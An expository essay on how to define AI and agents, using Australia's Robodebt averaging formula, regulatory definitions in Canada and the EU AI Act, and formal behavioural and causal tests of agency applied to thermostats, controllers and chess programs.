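Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed formula. The Department of Human Services ran it from 2015 to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the scheme compared the two. It divided the yearly income Y by the number of fortnights,

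A = Y / 26,

and if a person had reported less than A for a fortnight, it treated the difference as undeclared income. The department invited the person to prove otherwise, and if they failed to, it demanded part of the benefit back.

The formula gives the right answer only for people whose pay is the same all year. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Tax records show $26,000 for the year, so A is $1,000 a fortnight, and the scheme counts $13,000 as undeclared earnings. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (a simplified version of such rules), the scheme demands 0.5 × $900 = $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total, though the person owes nothing.

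Robodebt often produced wrong debts, and the Department of Human Services had reason to expect this. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the department compared averaged debts with manual calculations in 2014, before the scheme began, and just over 95% of them differed. The scheme left it to recipients to disprove a debt, but in a pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them. Between the 2017/18 and 2019/20 financial years, staff and systems used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, put the total at $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and estimated that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million.

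The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process broke social security law. The scheme closed in June 2020. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme.

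The averaging rule is a Level 0 system on Poretschkin's scale, because people specified the whole mapping in advance. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun as saying that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system". It would not be one under a definition that requires learning either. Clarke, in a case study of the scheme, describes its central step as "automated inferencing", but the inference was a leap from a yearly total to a fortnightly income, and no one derived the formula from data.

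Robodebt also casts doubt on the idea that written rules make it easy to trace a mistake and hold someone responsible. Anyone could read the formula, and the Royal Commission thought its weakness obvious. A lawyer in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law, but the scheme still ran for more than four years. It took a royal commission and then the National Anti-Corruption Commission to find out who was responsible. The latter concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Department of Social Services and the other by misleading the Ombudsman, and cleared four other people.

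The case is less clear as an argument about automation. Officials had used averaging before, though seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income was regular. From July 2015 staff applied it much more widely through a partly manual process, and the online system followed a year later. In 2017 the minister restored a manual step before any averaged calculation, but averaging was still used in at least half of the debts in later years. Automation helped the department pursue people on a scale it could not have managed before, but having a person in the process did not correct a bad rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) accordingly made recommendations about automated decision-making in general. It asked for a clear route to review, plain explanations of how a system works, publication of "business rules and algorithms" for experts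 to examine, and a body to monitor and audit such systems. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted all of the recommendations, at least in principle, and undertook to consider a legal framework.

### Scope based on risk

Schuett gives a more general reason not to use the word "AI" to define the scope of regulation. He argues that a legal definition should not cover cases that need no regulation or miss cases that do. It should also be precise, understandable, easy to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. He found that existing definitions of AI fail the first three of these six requirements, are debatable on the next two, and meet only the last. For example, many definitions include game-playing programs, which need no regulation, while a self-driving car that cannot recognise pedestrians might not count as "intelligent".

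Schuett proposes instead that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and define its causes. These may lie in how a system is made (such as by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards), what people use it for (such as facial recognition), or what it can do (such as make decisions without human involvement). Lawmakers can combine the three. Schuett gives the example of a regulation for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and based on supervised learning, in which developers train a system on labelled examples.

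Schuett's approach does not automatically cover rule-based systems. His example leaves them out because it names a learning technique, and he also suggests that a recruiting system based on simple statistics poses less risk than one based on supervised learning. Robodebt is a strong counterexample to the idea that simple systems are safe. The capabilities on Schuett's list cover rule-based systems better, since the EU's data protection law already refers to decisions made without human involvement and to decisions with "legal or similarly significant" effects. A debt demand clearly has such an effect. The reference to human involvement fits Robodebt less well, because the scheme kept producing false debts after it regained a manual step.

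Canada's federal government avoids that problem. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that replace an official's judgement and to those that only assist it, including by showing the official a score or a recommendation. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that these systems can range "from deterministic rules-based systems to advanced AI". The directive's own definition names rules-based systems alongside regression and predictive analytics, as the government's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* notes.

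The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers only administrative decisions, those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Its 2024 text required departments to assess a system's likely impact before putting it into production, publish the results, meet any stricter requirements the assessment triggered, and notify people before a decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025.

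A scheme like Robodebt would fall within these terms. It is harder to say whether they would have stopped it. An impact assessment might have revealed the 95% figure, and publication would have let outsiders check the formula. But Australian officials already had legal advice against the scheme and kept it from the Ombudsman. A department that does that could also fill in an impact assessment dishonestly.

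### Whether the category takes in nearly all software

The main objection to including rule-based systems is that almost every program follows rules that people wrote. If Foyer's keyword list is AI, a payroll program or a spreadsheet that adds up expenses seems to be AI too, and the term no longer distinguishes AI from other software. EU legislators faced this objection over the first draft of the AI Act, which listed techniques that counted as AI, including general statistical and optimisation methods. Poretschkin recounts that they dropped the list after critics complained that it would cover many conventional programs.

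One reply is to limit the category by use, so that a law lists areas such as credit, policing or hiring and ignores everything else. The EU does a version of this by leaving the systems it considers minimal-risk unregulated, according to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), but it sorts systems by risk only after they have qualified as AI. Lists of uses are precise and easy to apply, but someone has to keep adding to them, and a welfare agency may invent a harmful use before anyone has listed it.

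Another reply is to limit the definition to systems with certain consequences, as Canada does. This test covers harmful uses that nobody has listed, although it requires a judgement about each system's effects. It excludes the expenses spreadsheet and includes the averaging formula. It also excludes Deep Blue, which affected nobody's legal rights, so it can work for a regulator but cannot define what AI is.

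People who make the historical argument therefore tend to prefer to define AI by how a program works. On this view, a system counts as AI if it has an inference engine, a general procedure that chains rules or searches through possibilities to reach answers that nobody wrote in advance. The engine can be separated from the rules it uses. Stanford researchers removed the medical rules from MYCIN, called the remaining shell EMYCIN, and used it to build PUFF, which interpreted lung tests. The EU's definition is compatible with this view, since Recital 12 includes systems that reason from encoded expert knowledge.

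The two limits sort the section's examples very differently.

| System | Chains rules or searches while it runs? | Can affect someone's rights or interests? |
|---|---|---|
| Foyer's keyword list | No | Rarely |
| MYCIN | Yes | Yes, if doctors follow its advice |
| Deep Blue | Yes | No |
| Robodebt's averaging formula | No | Yes |

Only MYCIN passes both tests. A regulator who adopted the inference-engine limit to exclude payroll software would also exclude Robodebt. A historian who adopted the consequence limit would exclude computer chess.

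The inference-engine limit would also treat programs that give identical advice differently. If doctors could give only a fixed set of answers to MYCIN's questions, a programmer with enough time and storage could run every combination in advance and save the results in a table. The new program would look up its advice without an inference engine, and every patient would receive the same recommendation as before. A developer could do the same with a smaller system to escape a law that relied on this limit, and an inspector would need to see the code to notice.

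## The view that what counts is how a system acts while it runs

Other researchers look at whether a system pursues a goal and adjusts its steps to what it finds on the way, regardless of where its behaviour came from or whether it contains an inference engine. On this view, a system that does both is an agent even if people wrote every line of it, and a large trained model that only labels messages is not.

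The motive for this view is mostly practical. People can check a fixed sequence of steps before anything runs. If a system picks its steps as it goes, they have to watch it or limit what it can do, whether it is a hand-written planner or a language model. The word "goal" is a difficulty for this view, because ordinary usage does not settle whether a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees pursues that temperature or just reacts to its sensor.

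### Agents and programs in the 1990s

In 1995, when many researchers were already using "agent" loosely, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings surveyed the field and proposed a weak notion of an agent with four properties. An agent is autonomous, meaning that it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, meaning that it can communicate with other agents or people. It is reactive, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds in time, and proactive, meaning that it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. A stronger notion added mental terms such as belief and intention. Neither notion required learning. The rule-based email filter is autonomous and reactive, but it fails the weak notion because it only waits for mail and so is not proactive.

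Wooldridge and Jennings also compared ways of building agents, and Lassiter and Bent summarise the comparison. A deliberative agent holds a symbolic model of its surroundings and reasons about it, as Newell and Simon's hypothesis suggests it should. Builders of these agents struggled to translate the world into symbols accurately and quickly enough to be useful. A reactive agent has no such model, only rules that link conditions to actions. Rodney Brooks, the leading advocate of reactive designs, argued that intelligence develops through interaction with the world. Hybrid designs combine the two. Since a reactive agent can consist entirely of hard-coded rules, this tradition never treated "rule-based" and "agent" as opposites. But it did include a complaint like the one about keyword lists, that a purely reactive agent can act only in situations its designer considered beforehand.

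In their 1996 paper "Is it an Agent, or just a Program?", Stan Franklin and Art Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and it stops after each run. A spell checker that runs on command does not qualify for the same reasons, but one that watches someone type and corrects errors immediately might. A thermostat qualifies because switching on the heater changes the next temperature reading. Franklin and Graesser treated learning as an optional property of agents.

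This test answers the worry that, without a learning requirement, the category would include nearly all software. It excludes payroll programs and spreadsheets because they do not change what they sense, and it makes no reference to data. Like the inference-engine limit, it would probably exclude Robodebt's averaging formula, whose demands did not change the tax records it read. The weakest part of the definition is "its own agenda", because the householder chooses the thermostat's target and Franklin and Graesser gave no procedure for deciding whose agenda that is.

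### What OpenAI and Anthropic mean by an agent

Today's developers define agents mainly by control over the steps. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". In these systems, a language model manages the work, recognises when the task is complete, corrects mistakes, and hands control back to the user after a failure. The system also chooses among its tools according to the current state of the task. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* adds that agents "adapt mid-task", and the company's developer documentation mentions planning, working with other agents and keeping context across steps.

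OpenAI illustrates the difference with payment fraud. A traditional rules engine checks transactions against preset criteria, while an agent can consider context and flag a suspicious payment that breaks no rule. The example does not isolate the effect of the agent's control over its steps, because a regression fitted to past fraud can also flag such a payment without choosing any steps.

Anthropic has used a narrower and a wider definition of an agent. In the guide by Schluntz and Zhang, a system is an agent only if its model directs its own process, and Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps or hard-code a path. For its study of agent use, Anthropic noted that no agreed definition exists and counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. It could see the individual tool calls its customers' systems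 made, but often not the architecture around them. Under the wider definition, a workflow that always calls the same tool in the same place counts as an agent.

OpenAI's definition and Schluntz and Zhang's both require a language model. So does the software company LangChain's, one of several competing definitions quoted in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (Bent 2025), which describes an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow. Language models are learned, so these definitions restrict how a system is made as well as how it acts while it runs. The robot Shakey, whose program worked out its own sequences of actions around 1970, does not meet them because it had no language model. Requiring one is reasonable in a guide for people who build with language models, but not in a general account of agents.

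*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action dynamically, with limited resources, in an incompletely specified environment that includes people. The definition does not mention language models. Earlier systems had each of these properties, but according to the paper, their combination in one general-purpose system is new, and large general models made it possible.

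### Five dimensions of agenticness

Bent's response to the rival definitions was to replace the yes-or-no question with one of degree. Agenticness is the degree to which a system shows the characteristics that people commonly associate with agents, along five dimensions:

- Environmental interaction is how far a system perceives its surroundings and affects them.
- Learning and adaptation is its ability to improve its performance and modify its behaviour.
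- Autonomy is its capacity to operate without outside guidance.
- Goal-directed behaviour is its ability to form, understand and achieve objectives.
- Temporal coherence is its ability to stay logically consistent across memory, context and intent.

The rule-based email filter would score high on autonomy, low on environmental interaction and zero on learning. The agent filter would score higher on interaction and goals, and its learning score would depend on whether it keeps notes. People who disagree about whether either filter is an agent could still agree on these scores. But the framework sets no threshold, so it cannot replace a definition where a law or literature review needs a yes-or-no answer. Someone who holds strictly to the run-time view would drop learning from the list, or count only learning that happens during use.

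Lassiter and Bent collected measures for each dimension. One that researchers use for navigation is

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ),

where N is the number of attempts, Sᵢ is 1 if attempt i reached its destination and 0 if it did not, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route and pᵢ the length of the route taken. A system that needs 66 steps where 36 would do scores 36/66, or 0.55. This is a measure of competence at a task that the tester has chosen. A machine that follows the left-hand wall and happens to end up at the destination earns a score too, though nobody would say that it was heading there.

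### Whether a goal predicts the behaviour better than a mechanism

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the comparison between these stances into a calculation of the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, based only on its behaviour.

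A device, in this scheme, is a function that maps the system's past inputs and outputs to probabilities for its next output. An agent is described by a goal. The observer works out which action would be best for that goal at each step, and assumes that the system picks it most of the time and makes an error with some unknown probability ε. The observer starts at even odds and applies Bayes' rule to the recorded behaviour h:

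P(agent | h) = M_g(h) / (M_g(h) + M_d(h)).

Here M_d(h) is the probability of the recorded outputs, averaged over all the devices the observer considers, and M_g(h) is the same average over all the goals. The averaging penalises flexible explanations, because a class of devices that could have produced almost any behaviour gives a low probability to the behaviour that occurred.

For a system with two possible actions, the formulas are short. Suppose one action is always best for a goal u, and the system chose it k times in T steps. If every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of the record under that goal is

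π_u(h) = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from T. A device has a separate, unknown tendency for each situation it can be in. If it took one action a times and the other b times in a given situation, that situation contributes the factor

a! b! / (a + b + 1)!,

and M_d is the product of these factors.

Take a thermostat that can read "cold" or "warm" and switch a heater on or off. Over ten readings, five of each kind, it always switches on when cold and off when warm. Each situation contributes 5!·0!/6! = 1/6, so M_d = 1/36, or 0.028. Let the observer consider three goals with equal weight: to stay near 20 degrees, to get as hot as possible and to get as cold as possible. All ten actions suit the first goal, which gives 1/11. Only five suit each of the others, which gives 1/(11 × 252), close to nothing. The average is M_g = 0.031, and

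P(agent | h) = 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.028) ≈ 0.52.

Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance works, and Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge" because describing it as a device is about as simple as describing it as pursuing a goal. The 52% probability that it is pursuing a goal depends on the observer's choices. If the observer adds a fourth possible goal, keeping the room at 15 degrees, and the readings never fall below 18, the probability drops to 45%. With the original three goals, it rises to 90% after a hundred readings, because a device's responses to cold and warm have to be learned separately, while a single goal covers both.

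Suppose engineers train a heating controller by reinforcement learning, with rewards that favour comfort at low cost. Its inputs are whether the room is cold, whether electricity is cheap and whether anyone is home, which gives eight possible situations. If one action is best for that goal in each situation, and the controller takes it every time over sixteen readings, two per situation, then M_d = (1/3)⁸ ≈ 0.00015. With three candidate goals, of which only this one fits, M_g is about 1/3 × 1/17 ≈ 0.02, and the probability that the controller is an agent is about 99%.

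If a programmer wrote the same eight responses as eight hard-coded rules, the result would still be 99%, because the test uses only the record of behaviour, which is the same for both programs. A hard-coded program fails when its rules are simpler to state than any goal that would explain them, and passes when a short goal accounts for a long list of rules. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, the trained part that proposes moves. It plays well even without looking ahead, and a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

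They tried the method on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which the experimenter steered a triangle. The candidate devices reacted to the cell in front of them and to their own last move, which allowed more than 100 trillion rule tables. The candidate goals were the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to one that it was an agent. The method still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to a balloon that it could have reached in 36, because the route was hard to explain in any other way. It classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. Random movement over 100 steps fitted both descriptions badly, and the method gave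 a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

In one trajectory, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation was better if the agent could have only a single fixed goal, but the agent explanation was much better once Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal occasionally. The verdict therefore depends on which goals the observer considers and on whether the observer allows them to change.

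*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also compares actions with the best ones for a goal, reporting how often language model agents made an optimal move on grids with obstacles. Accuracy fell as the grids grew larger and more cluttered and as the agent stood further from the goal. Without a rival mechanical description of the agent's behaviour, a low score can mean either that the model does not pursue the goal or that it pursues it badly.

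The description test also has a theoretical weakness. In its most general form, it gives each device and each goal a starting weight according to the length of the shortest program that describes it. But a device description can include a program that interprets goals, so describing any agent as a device never adds more than the length of that interpreter. Orseau and colleagues considered a penalty for computing time, which weakens this effect but can make everything look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time agent descriptions need for planning. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on goals, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how heavy that penalty should be.

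### Whether the system would have adapted

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the description test considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, "it wants to stop the water" fits its behaviour, but the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider. They also point out that a system with only one yes-or-no choice already has such a short mechanical description that no goal could shorten it. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

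Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The chances of getting the cheese are

right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

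left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30,

so the mouse should go right. If someone moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, and the mouse has enough trials to find out, the two values swap and it should go left.

To turn this into a test, Kenton and colleagues split the description of a system into two layers. One holds the ordinary variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The other holds a mechanism for each variable, which fixes how that variable depends on its causes: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness p and the cheese location q. An experimenter then changes one thing at a time. There is a causal arrow from W to V if, for some values,

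P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′)),

where Y stands for all the other variables and "do" means that the experimenter sets a value instead of merely observing it. In the example, arrows run from both p and q to the mouse's decision rule.

Two further checks separate ends from means. First, if the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the floor is, so position was only a means. The mouse's response to the cheese's location does not depend on any later effect of getting the cheese, so the cheese is an end. Second, that response must disappear when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. An arrow that passes both checks links a decision to a goal, and a system with no such arrow contains no agent.

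Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure, which can be called the adaptation test, recovers the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions. One demanding assumption is that every agent responds optimally to every change the experimenter makes. If the assumptions don't hold, the procedure may find decisions where there are none.

To apply the test to a thermostat, suppose a heater warms a well-insulated room by one degree an hour, and the room keeps its temperature when the heater is off. The thermostat brings the room from 18 degrees to 20 in two hours. Then someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room by one degree an hour. At 18 degrees the thermostat switches the unit on, and it leaves the unit on as the temperature falls, so after five hours the room is at 13 degrees. The thermostat's rule has not changed, so by this test it is not an agent. But its designers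 would have written the opposite rule if they had known about the cooling unit, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

The same verdict applies to the trained controller. To keep the arithmetic short, we can assume that it senses only the temperature and that its reward is minus the temperature's distance from 20 degrees an hour later.

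| Room temperature | Action | Reward with the heater | Reward with the cooling unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | On | −1 | −3 |
| 18 | Off | −2 | −2 |
| 22 | On | −3 | −1 |
| 22 | Off | −2 | −2 |

Training with the heater teaches the controller to switch the device on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, and training with the cooling unit teaches it the reverse. If the engineers freeze the controller after the first training and then connect it to the cooling unit, it will chill a cold room exactly as the thermostat does. The controller is an agent only together with its training process. A controller that keeps training in use passes the test without help, though the room will be uncomfortable for some hours while it adjusts.

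A hard-coded rule alone can pass if it includes a check on its effects. The programmer might add, "If the room is colder after an hour of heating, reverse the outputs." The thermostat would then correct itself after one hour at 17 degrees, but it would fail if the heater started to work only at night, because its programmer had not thought of that. Search programs pass in a wider range of cases. A chess program that looks ahead using the rules of the game would find different moves if someone removed castling from those rules. The tester has to decide whether entering the new rule counts as giving the program information or as rebuilding it. A similar question arises for an agent built on a language model. If its prompt mentions that the "archive" tool now deletes messages, the agent may stop using the tool, although none of its parameters have changed.

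The two tests compare as follows, with the description test applied while the heater still works normally.

| System | Probability of an agent under the description test of Orseau and colleagues | Agent by itself under the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat, ten readings | 52% | No |
| Eight hand-written heating rules | 99% | No |
| Trained controller, frozen | 99% | No |
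| Trained controller that keeps training | 99% | Yes |

Both tests treat hand-written rules and a frozen controller with the same responses alike, as someone who disregards origin should want. But the two tests give different results for these systems. A system passes the description test if it behaves as if it had a goal in the conditions it meets. The adaptation test also covers conditions the system has not met, and for those conditions the process that produced it matters again. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition as an account of functional agency, which concerns what a system does, not what, if anything, it experiences.

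### How far the verdict depends on the description

Both tests require someone to choose first how to describe the system, and critics have long objected that this makes agency a matter of convenience. Dennett raised the problem himself, using the example of a lectern. An observer could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but this description predicts nothing the observer did not already know. For Dennett, a thing counts as having beliefs and desires when describing it that way reliably predicts its behaviour.

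A critic can still say that describing a machine as an agent is only a useful way of talking about it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies that if people need to treat a system as an agent in order to explain it, that is at least good evidence that it is one. This argument has some force for AlphaGo's network, where the mechanical description is unmanageable, but very little for the thermostat, whose whole mechanism can be described in one sentence.

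In a 2004 paper on the morality of artificial agents, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that whether a system is an agent depends on which of its features an observer takes into account. They called this set of features a level of abstraction. At a given level, a system is an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which its state changes. One of their examples was a program that filters email and learns its user's preferences. To an observer who sees only the messages going in and coming out, the program's rules change, so it can count as an agent. An observer who also reads the code sees a fixed procedure that updates some stored values, so the rules stay the same. By this reasoning, the regression filter that refits itself every night is adaptive to an owner who sees only its results, but not to the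 programmer who knows its code.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to every part of the concept of agency. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before judging whether a system meets each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

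The observer's role is easiest to see in the system's boundary. A person who feels their way with a stick can count as one system with the stick or as a separate system that uses it, and a thermostat may or may not include its heater. Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. The goal is harder to pin down, because any behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock that rolls downhill fits the goal of rolling downhill. Mathematically, if every outcome has a reward of zero, every action is optimal, so that goal is consistent with everything a system could do.

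For adaptivity, Abel and colleagues draw on the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The thermostat changes its output when the room gets colder, so it is adaptive if any change of output counts. It is not adaptive if only a change in how it maps readings to outputs counts, because that mapping stays the same. An earlier result by Abel and others generalises this to any policy, which an observer can classify as adaptive or fixed by choosing which changes of behaviour count. Abel and colleagues' wider argument that agency as a whole depends on a frame is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of frames and a proof to future work.

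The formal tests partly support them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives different results for different sets of variables. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the procedure identifies the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. They also analyse a training set-up in which one component, the critic, estimates how good each action is and another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about beliefs. When an observer interprets a system's internal states as a model of its surroundings, that model belongs as much to the observer as to the system.

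Several papers from 2026 try to exclude the thermostat by adding conditions on a system's internal workings. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), the thermostat does not meet the minimum for an agent because it only compares the temperature with a target. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an agent, and that a thermostat lacks the internal processes for evaluating alternatives. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects to any test based on keeping a steady state, since a flame and a hurricane do that too. It requires a system to regenerate its own organisation and to depend on that organisation to continue existing, which would presumably exclude every current software agent as well as the thermostat.

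The three papers agree about the thermostat but for different reasons, which would lead them to classify other systems differently. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) proposes that such disagreements arise because researchers differ over which of four levels counts as agency, so whether a system qualifies depends on the level an observer has in mind.

The best reply is that a verdict can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on a frame, and the police measure it relative to the road. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes the observer's choices in the definition of an agent, such as what counts as outside the system and over what period its effects matter. It rejects the charge of an "arbitrary observer effect" because these choices are part of specifying the system, and researchers can compare two systems under the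 same choices. Kenton and colleagues further restrict the choice of variables. The variables should represent things the investigator cares about, and it must be clear how to measure and change each one. Each variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no variable's value should rule out a value of another by definition.

Where to draw the system's boundary depends partly on the purpose of the question. An installer who wants to know whether a thermostat will handle a new cooling unit should draw the boundary around the thermostat, and the answer is no. Someone who wants to know whether the manufacturer's next model will suit cooling units should include the designers.

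Kenton and colleagues give a case with higher stakes. Other researchers had proposed that a recommender system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not the actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to push people towards more extreme opinions. In a diagram of the recommender and the user model, the proposal looked safe. But developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If recommendations changed people's opinions in a different way, the click data would differ, and so would the model and the recommendations. An investigator testing whether the system steers opinion therefore has to include the process that produced the user model. When that process is included, the result is that the system may steer opinion.

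This reply depends on how well people state their purpose. A developer who wants to keep a product outside a rule about agents can draw the boundary around a frozen model, while a regulator can include its tools, memory and retraining, and each verdict is correct for its own frame. Abel and colleagues see no settled principle for choosing between frames, although they suggest that predictive power, Dennett's criterion, might supply one. Researchers who compare many systems, such as reviewers who code studies by run-time features, need to use the same frame throughout. For adaptivity, naming the change in question solves the problem. The frozen heating controller adapts to a cold evening but not to a reversed heater, and an engineer can test both claims in an afternoon.

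## Borderline systems under the EU definition: scorecards, chess programs and expert systems

Under the EU's AI Act, a system either is AI or is not. Companies have no duties under the Act for software outside its definition, however much harm the software can do, and Robodebt's averaging formula would probably fall outside. For AI systems, the duties depend on use, and the European Commission expects the vast majority to face none. But Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses, and the Commission's *AI Act* web page gives the example of a score that denies someone a loan. Many lenders use scorecards built with simple statistics, so it matters to them whether these count as AI.

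### Inference in recital 12

Recital 12 describes the capability to infer as both the process of obtaining outputs, such as predictions or decisions, and the ability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The regression filter does both, because a fitting procedure derives its weights from old messages and the finished filter then scores new ones.

The Commission reads the inference condition, the decisive one in the definition, as referring mainly to the period when people build the system. Otherwise the condition would exclude very little, since a payroll program also obtains outputs from inputs.

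The recital covers reasoning from encoded expert knowledge as well as machine learning, but excludes rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This makes an expert system like MYCIN hard to classify, because its rules were also written solely by people.

The best way to reconcile the two passages is to distinguish carrying out a rule from reasoning with it. A program simply carries out a rule such as "Refuse applicants under 18", while MYCIN's inference engine used its rules as premises and combined them differently for each patient. But MYCIN reasoned while doctors used it, not while its developers built it, so it fits poorly with the Commission's emphasis on the building phase. The Commission leaves some room for such systems by adding that the elements of the definition need not all be present in both phases. It also describes expert systems as learning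 from the knowledge that experts encode, which is a very loose use of "learn".

### Four excluded groups

The Commission first published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. Under the guidelines, four groups of systems may fall outside the definition even though they infer "in a narrow manner", because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.

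| Excluded group | The Commission's examples | Reason it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up weather simulations or allocates satellite bandwidth | They make a computation more efficient and do not adjust a decision-making model "in an intelligent way" |
| Basic data processing | Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards | They follow fixed instructions, or only describe data |
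| Classical heuristics | A chess program that uses minimax search | They apply predefined rules and may adapt and generalise less well |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |

The Commission's guidance excludes basic data processing because of how programmers made it, and optimisation aids because of what people use them for. It would therefore exclude a deep neural network used to approximate cloud processes in a weather model, even though the network would be at the top of Poretschkin's five-level scale.

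The Commission excludes simple prediction systems from the definition because of their performance, which has odd results. A neural network that forecast share prices no better than their historical average would not count as AI. A sales forecaster could count as AI in a shop with erratic demand but not in one where demand is so steady that an average does just as well. The Commission probably had only trivial programs in mind, since all its examples are averages and similar baselines, but the paragraph refers to "all machine-based systems" whose performance a basic rule can achieve.

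### Chess programs

Paragraph 39 of the Commission's guidelines lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that make a system AI. Paragraph 48 gives a chess program as its example of a classical heuristic. The program uses minimax, the look-ahead search method that Deep Blue used.

The Commission notes that this kind of chess program can assess positions without having learned from data, and that heuristic methods may be less adaptable than systems that learn. Neither reason distinguishes the program from the systems in paragraph 39, because those systems do not learn from data either and the definition makes adaptiveness after deployment optional.

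Deep Blue fits both paragraphs, because its weights encoded grandmasters' knowledge, as in paragraph 39, and it was also a minimax program with a heuristic evaluation function. Samuel's checkers program searched in the same way but should count as AI because it learned most of its weights.

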